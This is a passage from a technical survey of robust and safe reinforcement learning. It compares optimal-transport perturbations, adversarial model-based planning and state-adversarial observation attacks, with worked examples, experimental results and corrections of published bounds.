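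All five tasks in the OTP experiments have deterministic dynamics. For these tasks, Theorem 1 therefore guarantees protection against deterministic disturbances within the uncertainty set, but not against every model in the set.

### Virtual transitions

OTP adds two small neural networks to a safe reinforcement learning algorithm. One looks for disturbances that lower the reward value, and the other for disturbances that raise the cost value. Each has two hidden layers of 64 units and reads the state, the action and the recorded next state. Its output δ has one number per coordinate, and the disturbed next state is

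g(s,a,s̃) = s + (s̃ − s)(1 + δ),

calculated separately in each coordinate. If the cart moves from 2.00 m to 2.10 m and δ = 0.02, the disturbed position is 2.102 m.

Training repeats these steps:

1. The current policy acts in the unmodified environment, and the algorithm stores the transitions in a replay buffer.
2. The algorithm draws a batch from the buffer and updates both perturbation networks by gradient steps, with a multiplier that enforces the displacement budget.
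3. Each stored transition then gets two virtual next states. The reward critic learns from r + γV_r at one of them, and the cost critic learns from c + γV_c at the other.
4. The policy update uses the two robust critics in place of ordinary ones.

OTP changes only the critics' targets, so the agent never visits the virtual states. This avoids the damage that an adversary could cause by pushing a real robot during training. SC-SAC shares this advantage, but it estimates the worst displacement from the local slope of the value function. OTP uses a perturbation network and evaluates the critic at the displaced state, so it does not need the value function to be linear across the displacement. Gradient training may still miss the worst displacement.

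### What the percentage form permits

The price that matches this form is the mean squared percentage change:

d(s̃,s′) = (1/n) Σᵢ ( (s′ᵢ − sᵢ)/(s̃ᵢ − sᵢ) − 1 )² = ‖δ‖²/n,

where n is the number of coordinates. The designer does not have to decide how many metres count for as much as one metre per second, because every coordinate has its own movement as its unit.

This form also suits some physical errors. In the earlier example, a 1.1 kg cart gained 9 per cent less speed from every push than the simulator's 1 kg cart. A velocity disturbance of δ = −0.09 reproduces this error for any push. The error disappears when no force acts, whereas a fixed ball still allows errors then. As with other rectangular disturbances, though, δ can change from step to step.

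The adversary cannot disturb a coordinate that the nominal model leaves unchanged, because s̃ᵢ − sᵢ is zero and stays zero when multiplied by 1 + δ. It can therefore make a moving cart overshoot but cannot move a parked one. The best policy on the platform would approach the edge in careful steps and then park at 2.11 m, where the non-robust policy also parks. A gust of wind or a sloping floor could then push the cart off. Under an additive ball with ε = 0.02 m, the cart stops at 2.09 m instead.

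The budget is looser than the theorem's. Theorem 1 has a separate limit for each state and action, but the algorithm uses one limit for the average over the replay buffer:

E[ ‖δ‖² ] ≤ n · 0.02².

The adversary can use less of its budget in states where disturbances do little harm and more where the value changes quickly. Queeney and colleagues interpret this as giving each state-action pair its own radius, with a fixed average. The designer does not choose these radii, and they may change as new data enters the buffer. Abdullah and colleagues similarly relaxed the constraint by averaging the Wasserstein distance over states and actions.

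The "2 per cent average" in the experiments is thus a root mean square. For stability, the algorithm also clips every output to between −4 and 4 per cent, a step described only in the appendix. The square of a 4 per cent disturbance is four times the permitted average, so the adversary could disturb every coordinate by 4 per cent in a quarter of the transitions and do nothing in the rest. Clipping rules out the rare long jumps that an average bound alone would allow. In practice, OTP combines a pointwise bound of 4 per cent per coordinate with an average budget that limits how often the adversary can approach it.

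### Experiments

Queeney and colleagues tested OTP on five simulated tasks from the Real-World RL Suite, a set of control problems with safety constraints. In one task, a cart had to swing up a pole while staying within a range of positions. In two others, a two-legged walker had to walk or run without moving its joints too fast, and in the last two, a four-legged robot had to walk or run without bending its joints too far. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps. Each step gave a reward between 0 and 1 and a cost of 0 or 1, and the safety budget was 100.

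For each task, five policies were trained from different random seeds, for one million steps each, in a single environment. Each policy then ran for ten episodes in each of several environments with one physical parameter changed. The pole's length varied by up to 25 per cent in either direction, the walker's torso length ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 around a training value of 0.3, and the density of the four-legged robot's torso varied by up to 50 per cent.

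All methods used CRPO as the underlying algorithm, which maximises reward when the latest batch of data satisfies the constraint and minimises cost otherwise. Reward and cost in the table are relative to standard safe training.

| Method | Constraint met | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OTP | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Adversarial actions, 10% | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 |
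| Adversarial actions, 5% | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| Domain randomization, right parameter | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomization, wrong parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |

Policies from standard training met the constraint 97 per cent of the time during training but in only about half of the test cases. OTP raised the test figure to 87 per cent and cut the cost by two thirds. Its average reward was also higher than that of standard training, although in most tasks it was lower in the unchanged environment.

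OTP also raised the share of safe test cases, from 62 to 92 per cent, when used with a different safe algorithm instead of CRPO. This algorithm adjusts a penalty on the cost during training. It reacts to violations more slowly than CRPO, and its policies broke the constraint more often during training.

#### Adversarial actions

The adversarial competitor trains with a second policy that takes over the robot's actions in a random 5 or 10 per cent of steps to raise the cost. At 10 per cent it was as safe as OTP (the difference between 88 and 87 per cent was not statistically significant), but it earned significantly less reward. At 5 per cent its reward matched OTP's, but it was significantly less safe. It did best on the four-legged robot, while OTP met the constraint more often in the other three tasks.

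The methods differed most clearly in how many violations occurred during training. The adversary caused real violations, and on the four-legged tasks adversarial training had the most of any method, even though the finished policies had almost none. OTP had the fewest training violations overall. This is probably the strongest argument for virtual transitions when a robot has to learn outside a simulator.

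#### Domain randomization

The informed version of domain randomization varied the same parameter as the tests, over the middle half of the test range. It earned the highest reward but met the constraint less often than OTP, especially when the walker or the four-legged robot ran in conditions outside the training range. Because it optimises average performance, better results elsewhere can make up for poor results in a few environments.

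The uninformed version varied the pole's mass instead of its length, or the ground's friction instead of the torso's length or density. Its policies were barely safer than those from standard training, and on the cart task they broke the constraint in more test cases. Including the first version makes the comparison fairer to domain randomization, because it shows what the method can do when the designer guesses correctly. As in the SC-SAC experiments, no version varied both parameters together.

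#### Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty

The method most similar to OTP is Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty (RAMU), which Queeney and Benosman (2023) introduced in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*. RAMU disturbs next states by the same formula but uses random disturbances instead of an adversary. For each stored transition, it draws five disturbances of up to 20 per cent per coordinate, with an average size of 10 per cent. It then ranks the five resulting targets and takes a weighted average. With the published settings, the worst target gets a weight of about 0.46 and the best about 0.06.

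Queeney and Benosman prove that this weighting protects against the worst reweighting of the random models, which is a weaker guarantee than protection against the worst model. Consistent with this, RAMU earned about the same reward as OTP but met the constraint significantly less often.

OTP's 2 per cent disturbances protect better than RAMU's 10 per cent ones because an adversary makes them all lower the value, whereas random disturbances partly cancel. If n coordinates affect the value equally and linearly, OTP's adversary lowers the value in proportion to 0.02n, and RAMU's weighting lowers it in proportion to about 0.06√n. OTP's smaller disturbances therefore lower the value more once n exceeds about ten.

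RAMU's paper also includes a control that the OTP paper leaves out. When Queeney and Benosman took a plain average of the five targets, the share of safe test cases still rose from 51 to 74 per cent. The tasks and test environments were the same as in the OTP paper, so random noise in the critics' targets can achieve almost two thirds of OTP's improvement without any worst-case reasoning. The adversary seems to account for a smaller part, but this split is inexact because the disturbances differed in size.

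As with SC-SAC, the test conditions went well beyond what the guarantee covers, and Queeney and colleagues do not expect their policies to remain safe in every test. They did not compare OTP with SC-SAC, so the experiments do not show whether a budget spread over many transitions works better than the same limit applied to each transition.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Several later papers address the choice of radius, which OTP leaves to the designer. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the transport cost between next-state distributions and argues that an attack of fixed strength tends to be too destructive in some situations and too weak in others. It adapts the strength during training, and policies trained this way did better than those trained with a fixed or randomly drawn radius. *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) ties the radius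 to the agent's uncertainty about the environment, so the set can shrink as the agent learns. The paper does not yet extend its exact operator to continuous states.

On the theoretical side, *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) studies constrained problems with long-run average costs instead of discounted ones, and includes Wasserstein sets. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) uses the same kind of dual to derive policy gradients for fixed-length tasks, with a Wasserstein set that can vary by state and action.

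*Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* (Huang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) fits a diffusion model, a neural network that generates random samples, to recorded transitions and places the uncertainty set around it. Such a model's predictions normally follow a continuous distribution, so a function can describe the worst transport plan. The paper's error bounds separate errors in the critic from errors in the nominal model, which the OTP analysis does not do. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) uses the optimal transport set only after training, when the agent is acting.

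New comparisons have so far provided more evidence about RAMU than about OTP. *Fuz-RL* (2026) reports a higher average return than RAMU in 83 per cent of 36 experiments, but a lower average risk in only 53 per cent, which suggests that RAMU trades reward for safety. *RobustRLlib* (2026) provides a broader set of tests, with 220 configurations in four families of tasks. Some of its tests change several things at once, whereas the OTP experiments changed one parameter at a time.

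## Disturbing a learned model at inference time

SC-SAC and OTP require the designer to choose the size of the disturbance before training, and changing it means training again. Herremans and colleagues leave the trained agent unchanged and add the adversary only when the agent acts. The agent plans each action against disturbed predictions, so the designer can adjust the size of the disturbance at any time.

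The predictions come from a nominal model, a neural network fitted to transitions from the training environment. The next-state set is a ball centred on the model's prediction, so its radius must cover the model's error as well as the simulator's. If the model's predicted cart position is off by up to 0.5 cm relative to the simulator, and the simulator's is off by up to 2 cm relative to the real platform, the ball needs a radius of 2.5 cm to be certain of containing the cart's real next position.

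### One decision

The agent is trained with model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which learns several transition models and trains a Soft Actor-Critic policy on transitions they generate. After training, the policy, the models and the estimate V of the policy's value stay fixed.

In each state, a planner proposes sequences of actions, starting from what the trained policy would do. For the first action in a sequence, the model predicts a next state s̄. The adversary then looks for a displacement δ that lowers the value, by repeating the update

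δ ← Proj( δ − α · ∇V(s̄ + δ) / ‖∇V(s̄ + δ)‖₂ ).

Each update moves δ a distance α in the direction that decreases V fastest. If δ is then longer than ε, the projection Proj shortens it to length ε without changing its direction. This procedure is projected gradient descent, and the permitted displacements form an L2 ball, where length is Euclidean distance.

Suppose the state has two coordinates, and V has constant slopes of 3 and 4 along them, with α = 0.05 and ε = 0.06. The first update gives δ = (−0.03, −0.04). The second would give (−0.06, −0.08), which has length 0.10, so the projection shortens it to (−0.036, −0.048). This disturbance lowers V by 0.30. In the experiments, one to three updates were always enough to reach a local minimum.

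The model makes its next prediction from the displaced state, the adversary moves that prediction too, and the rollout continues for N steps. The rollout's score is the discounted sum of the predicted rewards plus the discounted value of the last state. The planner shifts its proposals towards the action sequences with the best scores and repeats the process, seven times per decision in the experiments. The agent carries out only the first action, observes the real next state and plans again, which is known as model-predictive control.

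Herremans and colleagues describe their uncertainty set as an optimal transport set based on Euclidean distance. However, the projection limits each displacement, so the algorithm enforces a pointwise bound rather than an average one.

Unlike SC-SAC's gradient penalty, the search recalculates the slope after each move, so it can follow a curved value function. It can still go the wrong way. For example, when a cart is heading to 2.10 m, V rises towards the edge of the platform, so gradient descent moves the cart back to 2.08 m, away from the far worse states beyond the edge.

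### An adversary that looks one step ahead

Ideally the adversary would minimize the robust value, which accounts for later disturbances. Learning that value would require more training, so the adversary minimizes the nominal value V instead. It picks the state that would be worst if all disturbances stopped afterwards.

For a one-step rollout, this is exactly the robust Bellman update applied to V. Repeating the update would converge to the robust value, but with γ = 0.9, a single update is only guaranteed to reduce the largest error by a tenth.

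A two-step rollout differs from two robust updates because its adversary minimizes V at both steps, whereas the adversary in the second update minimizes 𝒯V, the value after one further disturbance. Suppose the adversary can move the system to state A, with a nominal value of 5, or to state B, with a nominal value of 6. No later disturbance can do harm from A, but one more disturbance at B would reduce the return to zero. The rollout's adversary chooses A because its nominal value is lower, although B is the worst case.

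Herremans and colleagues note that longer rollouts are more pessimistic, but the scores may still settle well above the policy's robust value. For a fixed policy with an exact model and exact values, each added step replaces V(s_N) with a reward and the value of a disturbed next state, which can lower the score but not raise it. The score cannot fall below the robust value, because the robust adversary could have chosen the same disturbances.

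Herremans and colleagues acknowledge the missing guarantee but argue that the two adversaries will often choose the same disturbance. A Hopper that is about to fall has a low value under either value function, and both values are zero once it has fallen.

### Predictions outside the training data

A learned model is reliable only near the transitions it was trained on. Disturbances move the rollout away from those transitions, for instance by changing a joint's angle without the velocity needed to produce that change. The planner also moves it away by trying actions that the trained policy would not take. In both cases, the model has to extrapolate, and an error in one prediction becomes part of the input to the next.

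*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) found that world models made physically implausible predictions most often in states with little training data. In Pong, for example, a model teleported the ball back into play after a point. A planner can come to rely on such errors because it selects the actions with the best predicted outcome. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in a maze task. As the planner followed gradients through the model, the predicted distance to the goal shrank but the distance in the simulator did not.

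Herremans and colleagues limit the damage by comparing the models in the ensemble. The models had different training samples, so they tend to agree where data was plentiful and to diverge elsewhere. The measure of disagreement is the largest distance between any two predictions:

max over i, j of ‖pᵢ(s,a) − pⱼ(s,a)‖₂.

When it exceeds a threshold h, the rollout stops. The threshold was 5.0 on Hopper and 0.05 on Reacher, where a jointed arm has to reach a target. On Reacher, the planner performed better than the original policy alone when it used this rule, but worse when it didn't.

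The rule can miss errors because models with the same gap in their data can agree on a wrong prediction. Stopping a rollout early also means that no further disturbances are applied to its action sequence. If the nominal value is used at the end of a shortened rollout, as it is for a full one, a sequence that leads into unfamiliar states may get a better score than it should.

### Results on Hopper and Reacher

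Herremans and colleagues trained five agents per task from different random seeds, using 125,000 environment steps on Hopper and 15,000 on Reacher. They then changed torso mass and friction on Hopper, and joint damping and gear ratio on Reacher. Each agent's score was its average return over 20 episodes.

| Setting | Hopper | Reacher |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| Rollout depth | 40 | 5 |
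| Disagreement threshold | 5.0 | 0.05 |

(The formulas in the paper write the radius as r², while its list of settings gives r. The values here are those of r. Taken literally, the formulas would make the radii 0.0036 and 0.09.)

Robust planning reduced the loss of performance in every test, including those that changed two parameters at once. A control version used the same planning and stopping rule but no disturbances. On Hopper, planning alone often did not help, so the improvement came from the adversary. On Reacher, planning alone made the agent considerably more robust. *Inherently Robust Control Through Maximum-Entropy Learning-Based Rollout* (2025) likewise uses planning rollouts to improve robustness without an adversary.

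On Hopper, radii of 0.045, 0.06 and 0.075 gave similar robustness, but performance declined at 0.12. Longer rollouts helped up to 70 steps, beyond which the model's accumulated errors abruptly outweighed the benefit. On Reacher, rollout length made little difference.

Herremans and colleagues tuned the radius and the disagreement threshold by hand. They raised the radius from 0.01 until performance in the unchanged environment collapsed, lowered the threshold to restore it, and repeated this until robustness stopped improving. Measuring robustness requires altered environments, so the final settings were probably chosen partly from tests like the reported ones. This makes choosing the radius after training less useful in practice, since a designer may have no altered system to tune on.

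Planning each decision also takes time, about 0.015 s on Reacher and 0.09 s on Hopper with an RTX 4090 graphics card. The Hopper figure is for a depth of 20, half the depth used in the main experiments. In the standard versions of these tasks, the agent acts every 0.02 s on Reacher and every 0.008 s on Hopper. The planner is therefore fast enough for a real arm with Reacher's timing, but more than ten times too slow for a real robot with Hopper's timing.

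The experiments cover two fairly simple tasks and do not include another robust method. They show that disturbed planning can improve an existing agent, but not whether it can replace robust training.

### Training against a pessimistic model

Two years earlier, Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2024), in *Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Adversarial Auxiliary Model*, had put the adversary into training. Their algorithm, RMBPO, adds a second network to MBPO. This network reads the learned model's prediction p, a Gaussian distribution over next states and rewards, and produces a more pessimistic Gaussian g. Its training minimizes

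KL(g‖p) + η · E[ ln g(s′,r) · (r + γV(s′)) ],

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The first term keeps g close to p, and the second makes outcomes with high returns less likely. The policy then learns from transitions drawn from g. The weight η controls the pessimism, so the method penalizes the disturbance instead of enforcing a fixed radius.

Kullback-Leibler divergence measures a displacement relative to the model's own uncertainty. If two Gaussians have the same standard deviations σᵢ and their means differ by Δᵢ in each coordinate, the divergence is

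Σᵢ Δᵢ² / (2σᵢ²).

Suppose small random forces give the cart's next velocity a standard deviation of 0.01 m/s. Over a step of 0.05 s, its position then has a standard deviation of 0.00025 m. If the penalty for a shift is half the square of its size in standard deviations, it is 2 for a velocity shift of 0.02 m/s and 3,200 for a position shift of 0.02 m. Both shifts have the same L2 norm, so an L2 ball around the predicted next state that allows one also allows the other.

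The pessimistic model learned for Hopper fits this pattern. It changed some angular velocities by hundredths of a radian per second, but heights and joint angles by only millionths of a metre or radian. It sped up the torso's rotation and slowed the thigh and leg joints, which makes the robot harder to control. These faults are more plausible than a sudden jump in position.

Herremans and colleagues added noise to the actions during training because a Kullback-Leibler set, unlike the L2 ball, requires a random nominal model.

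The 2024 tests used three seeds. RMBPO outperformed MBPO in most of the altered environments, and its results often fell between those of non-robust algorithms and those of RARL, whose adversary can interfere with the simulator. An extended version, *Robust Reinforcement Learning in a Sample-Efficient Setting* (2025), reports that RMBPO matched or beat other robust methods with less data. RMBPO had fewer episodes with very low returns than MBPO, but its return in the unchanged environment was sometimes lower.

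The extended version also bounds how far the policy's real return can fall below its return in the pessimistic model. The bound depends partly on the total variation distance between the pessimistic and learned models, which the Kullback-Leibler divergence bounds. A next-state ball gives no comparable bound, because if the learned model is deterministic, even a tiny displacement produces the maximum total variation distance of 1.

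In *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) train the policy and the adversarial model together from a fixed dataset, treating the training as a game between a leader and a follower. Their method outperformed earlier ones on noisy versions of standard robot tasks and roughly matched the best of them without noise.

### Disturbances in a learned state space

The states of Hopper and Reacher consist of measured quantities such as angles and velocities. Many newer world models instead compress camera images into a vector called a latent state. Distances between latent states have no fixed physical meaning, so a ball around a prediction may contain impossible outcomes and leave out likely ones.

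Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, tested this with a simulated car that had to avoid a circular zone. They computed exactly which states were unsafe under the worst disturbance and compared the results with the classifications of a safety filter trained in the latent space. A filter based on a Euclidean ball classed 79 per cent of the safe states as unsafe when the disturbance could reverse the steering, and 25 per cent of the unsafe states as safe when the disturbance shifted the car's position.

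The paper's own method, LUCID, uses a Kullback-Leibler set and penalizes the adversary for entering unfamiliar latent states. Its error rates were all below 7 per cent. Without this penalty, the filter rejected 38 per cent of the safe states in the steering test and 76 per cent in the position test, because the adversary had found latent states that looked disastrous but could not occur.

LUCID trains its adversary in advance and can use it while the robot acts. In one test, a robot arm had to slide a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The robot's policy proposed eight sequences of actions, the adversary produced a bad but plausible outcome for each, and the robot carried out the sequence whose outcome was the least bad. Success rose from 35 to 70 per cent, over 20 trials per method. Seo and Bajcsy caution that the adversary cannot find outcomes that the world model has not learned to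 represent.

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan et al., 2026) places an ellipsoid of possible errors around each predicted latent state and uses a linear approximation of the dynamics to calculate how these errors could spread over the planning horizon. The planner then keeps the whole range of predicted states within the safety limits and close to familiar data. Because the calculation covers every disturbance in the ellipsoid, the method does not search for a single worst disturbance or depend on a one-step adversary, although the linear approximation introduces errors of its own.

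In one simulated task, an arm had to move a cube without raising its gripper above 9 cm. The planner stayed within the limit in 94 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for a version that ignored prediction errors. Each decision took about 0.36 s on an RTX 4090.

Agrawal and colleagues use bounded disturbances to improve the model itself. They shift the latent states and actions in the training data, within fixed limits, in the direction that most increases the prediction error, and train the model to predict correctly anyway. Their gradient-based planner then matched or outperformed a standard sampling-based planner in a tenth of the time.

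An attacker can also change a model's predictions through its inputs, without directly altering its latent states. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) describes attacks that alter the camera images so that the model mispredicts the effects of the agent's actions, while the real environment stays the same.

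## State-adversarial attacks: a ball around the observation

A robot can fail even when it moves exactly as the simulator predicts, because its sensors may report the wrong state. If a car's satellite navigation is off by a few metres, the car may hit a wall while obeying every command. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard model of such errors, the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). In an SA-MDP, the adversary picks a state from a bounded set around the true state and shows it to the agent, leaving the true state unchanged.

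### The state-adversarial decision process

An SA-MDP is an ordinary decision process with an extra set of states B(s) for each state s. When the system is in s, the adversary picks a state ŝ from B(s) and shows it to the agent. The agent draws its action from π(·|ŝ), and the environment computes the reward and the next state from that action and the true state s. In the experiments, B(s) contains every ŝ with ‖ŝ − s‖_∞ ≤ ε, so each coordinate of the observation can be wrong by up to ε.

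The worst-case value of a fixed policy satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of E[ r(s,a) + γV(s′) ], with a drawn from π(·|ŝ) and s′ from p(·|s,a).

Zhang and colleagues prove that repeated updates converge to this value. They also show that the adversary faces an ordinary MDP, in which its actions are the false states it can show the agent and its reward is the negative of the agent's.

They warn that the problem can become trivial if the adversary has no bound, because it could then show the agent the same state at every step.

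### The order of events

| | Next-state set | SA-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| What the adversary moves | The system | The sensor reading |
| What the agent sees before acting | The true, displaced state | A false state near the true one |
| Where the next transition starts | The displaced state | The true state |

A next-state disturbance therefore stays in the system until the agent corrects it, and the agent has the information to do so. A false reading does harm only if it changes the agent's action.

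Suppose the controller is given the cart's starting position, 2.00 m, and the cart always moves exactly as commanded. If the controller has memory, it can command a 0.11 m move once and then zero forever. The cart then stays at the very edge of the platform, and false readings cannot move it because the controller ignores the sensor.

Ignoring the sensor is a serious mistake when the adversary can move the cart itself. Even if the controller stops the cart short of the edge, at 2.05 m, and then ignores the sensor, an adversary with ε = 0.02 m pushes the cart 2 cm further at each step and sends it over the edge on the fourth. The controller therefore needs to correct promptly for next-state disturbances, although correcting can be harmful when the observation is disturbed instead.

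### Why a best policy may not exist

Under standard conditions, a rectangular robust MDP has a stationary policy that is best from every starting state. The agent sees the true state, so its choice in one state does not restrict its choice in another. An algorithm can therefore carry out the maximisation in the robust Bellman equation separately at each state.

In an SA-MDP the adversary still chooses independently in each state, which makes it easy to evaluate a fixed policy. But the agent cannot choose independently for each true state, because the action distribution π(·|ŝ) applies in every state where the adversary can show ŝ, and these states may need different actions.

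Zhang and colleagues demonstrate the problem with three states and two actions, "stay" and "move". Moving takes the agent from S1 to S2, from S2 to S3 and from S3 back to S1. The agent earns 1 whenever it moves out of S1 or stays in S2 or S3, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary can show any of the three states. (The printed list of transitions and rewards has slips, so this description follows the values that the paper calculates.)

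Without an adversary, the best policy moves in S1 and stays in S2 and S3. It earns 1 at every step, a return of 100. The adversary can ruin it by showing S2 when the agent is in S1, and S1 when the agent is in S2 or S3. The agent then always does the wrong thing. Under the worst attack, some simple policies have these values:

| Policy | From S1 | From S2 | From S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in S1, stay in S2 and S3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
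| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

No policy is best from all three states. To earn 100 from S2, the agent must stay whatever state it observes, because the adversary can show it any state. But a policy that always stays earns nothing from S1. The example also shows that randomising can help, because no deterministic policy does as well as a coin toss from every state. In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy always does at least as well as any randomised one from every state.

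A next-state adversary would be harmless here. The first policy in the table earns 1 in each of the three states, so it would still earn 100 even if the adversary could move the agent to any of them after every step.

Memory can partly make up for false readings. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) showed that an agent facing a fixed adversary is in a partially observable MDP, where past readings and actions help to reveal the true state. The paper gives the example of a small grid with a target and several traps, where the adversary can shift the reported position by one cell. The ordinary optimal policy, stored in a table rather than a neural network, repeatedly runs into a trap, but a policy with eight memory states gets almost the full reward against the same adversary.

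Researchers do not always distinguish the two kinds of disturbance. Queeney and colleagues list State-Conservative Policy Optimization among methods that corrupt observations, and later in the same paper among methods that use Wasserstein sets of transition models. The order of events supports the second description, because the agent in Kuang and colleagues' method observes the displaced state and receives its reward there. But the method's faulty policy update resembles an observation problem, because it treats the agent as if it could not distinguish the states in a ball.

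### From an observation error to a next-state error

An observation error affects the system only through the action, so its effect on the next state depends on how strongly the policy reacts to the reading and how strongly the system reacts to the action. Suppose that the model f is deterministic and that, for some constants L and K,

‖f(s,a) − f(s,b)‖ ≤ L‖a − b‖ for all actions a and b,

‖π(s) − π(ŝ)‖ ≤ K‖s − ŝ‖ for all states s and ŝ.

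These are Lipschitz conditions, which limit how fast a function can change. If the reading is wrong by at most ε, the action is wrong by at most Kε, and therefore

‖f(s,π(ŝ)) − f(s,π(s))‖ ≤ LKε.

The system lands inside a next-state set of radius LKε. For example, a controller that sends the cart to 2.09 m commands a displacement of 2.09 − ŝ. The cart then lands at 2.09 + (s − ŝ), so a sensor error of up to 2 cm puts it between 2.07 and 2.11 m. Here L = K = 1 and ε = 0.02 m, so the next-state set has radius 0.02 m, and false readings can put the cart anywhere in it.

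The wrong action may also change the reward directly, for instance by using more energy. If the reward changes by at most M per unit of action, each step costs up to MKε more, and the whole run up to MKε/(1 − γ). For a fixed policy this gives

worst value under observation errors of size ε ≥ worst value under next-state errors of size LKε − MKε/(1 − γ).

The inequality holds because a next-state adversary could produce every sequence of states that the false readings cause. A policy that performs well under worst-case next-state errors also performs well under sufficiently small sensor errors.

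If the designer trains with a fixed next-state radius δ, the guarantee covers only sensor errors up to δ/(LK), a limit that changes as the policy learns because K depends on the policy. Neural networks can have a very large K. Zhang and colleagues attacked a Q-learning agent that won Pong by the maximum 21 points. When they changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range, the agent lost by 21. No finite K exists for policies that switch abruptly between actions.

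The converse fails because there may be no action that produces a given displacement. No force moves the cart 2 cm without changing its velocity, so no false reading can make a controller do this. Hopper has three motors and an 11-dimensional state, so its actions reach at most a three-dimensional part of the ball around the predicted state. Even when a suitable action exists, the policy may not choose it at any state in B(s). For example, a policy that always takes the same action is unaffected by observation attacks but may have no protection against a real push.

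Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, connect the two disturbances differently. Let D be the value function range, the difference between the policy's highest and lowest state values in the undisturbed environment. With rewards between −1 and 1, their bounds are

loss from changed transitions ≤ 2γ·τ_P·D / (1 − γ),

loss from false observations ≤ γ·τ_π·D / (1 − γ) + 2τ_π / (1 − γ).

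Here τ_P is the largest total variation distance between the original and changed transitions, and τ_π is the largest such distance between the policy's actions at the true and false states. Ying and colleagues conclude that a smaller value range protects against both disturbances.

In the three-state example, the best policy has a value of 100 in every state, so D = 0, and the first bound correctly gives no loss from changed transitions. The extra term in the second bound still allows a loss of up to 200 from false readings, and the actual loss is 100. Reducing the value range therefore does not by itself protect an agent from false readings. The first bound is also uninformative for small displacements in a deterministic simulator, where τ_P jumps to 1. The Lipschitz argument avoids this problem by measuring distance.

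### How feedback gain affects each disturbance

A one-dimensional system shows why the two disturbances can favour different policies. Let

x′ = x + u, with u = −kx.

The controller tries to bring x to zero, and the gain k sets what fraction of the error it removes in one step. With an observation error e, it uses x + e in place of x:

x′ = x − k(x + e) = (1 − k)x − ke.

The observation error thus acts as a next-state error of size k|e|. A real next-state error w is not multiplied by k and gives x′ = (1 − k)x + w.

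If each step adds a disturbance of size at most d, then for gains between 0 and 2 the state eventually stays within

d / (1 − |1 − k|)

of zero, or comes as close to that range as we like. Setting d = ε for next-state errors and d = kε for observation errors gives these limits:

| Gain k | Next-state errors up to ε | Observation errors up to ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10ε | ε |
| 0.5 | 2ε | ε |
| 1 | ε | ε |
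| 1.5 | 2ε | 3ε |
| 1.9 | 10ε | 19ε |

A low gain lets real displacements pile up because the controller removes little of each one, but it does not reduce the long-run damage from the worst false reading. A sensor that always reads ε too high brings the system to rest at −ε for any gain between 0 and 1, and a low gain only delays this. With k = 1 the state reaches −ε in one step, whereas with k = 0.1 it covers about two thirds of the distance in ten steps.

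A gain of 1 is therefore a good choice against both worst cases. The two kinds of error require conflicting gains only when they are random. If the errors are independent from step to step with variance σ², the long-run variance of x is σ²/(k(2 − k)) for next-state errors and kσ²/(2 − k) for observation errors. At k = 0.1, these variances are 5.3σ² and 0.05σ², because a low gain averages out sensor noise but lets next-state disturbances accumulate. When both kinds of error are present, each with variance σ², the best gain is about 0.62.

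### Smoothing the policy or lowering the value estimate

Most defences against false observations try to stop the policy from reacting strongly to small changes in the reading. Zhang and colleagues justify this with their Theorem 5, which bounds the loss under the strongest attack:

max over s of { V_π(s) − V_attacked(s) } ≤ α · max over s and ŝ in B(s) of TV( π(·|s), π(·|ŝ) ).

TV is the total variation distance. The constant α does not depend on the policy, so an algorithm can tighten the bound by making the policy's actions similar across each ball.

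The printed constant, 2R·(1 + γ/(1 − γ)²), where R is the largest absolute reward, is slightly too small. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until its first mistake, then −1 for that step and every later one. If an attack causes a mistake with a small probability τ per step, the agent loses almost 200τ at γ = 0.9, but the printed bound is only 182τ. The proof omits a factor of 1/(1 − γ) in one term. Restoring it gives α = 2R/(1 − γ)². The correction does not affect the argument for smoothing the policy.

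*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the bound for neural-network policies as a constant times K̃ε, where K̃ is an upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant computed from its weights. Pruning a trained network sets some weights to zero, which cannot raise K̃, so it never worsens the guarantee. The guarantee is often too weak to be useful. With γ = 0.99, rewards up to 1, action noise with a standard deviation of 1, K̃ = 1 and ε = 0.075, it allows a loss of about 600, although the expected returns of any two policies differ by at most 200.

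For PPO, the method of Zhang and colleagues, SA-PPO, adds a penalty at every visited state:

½ · max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)).

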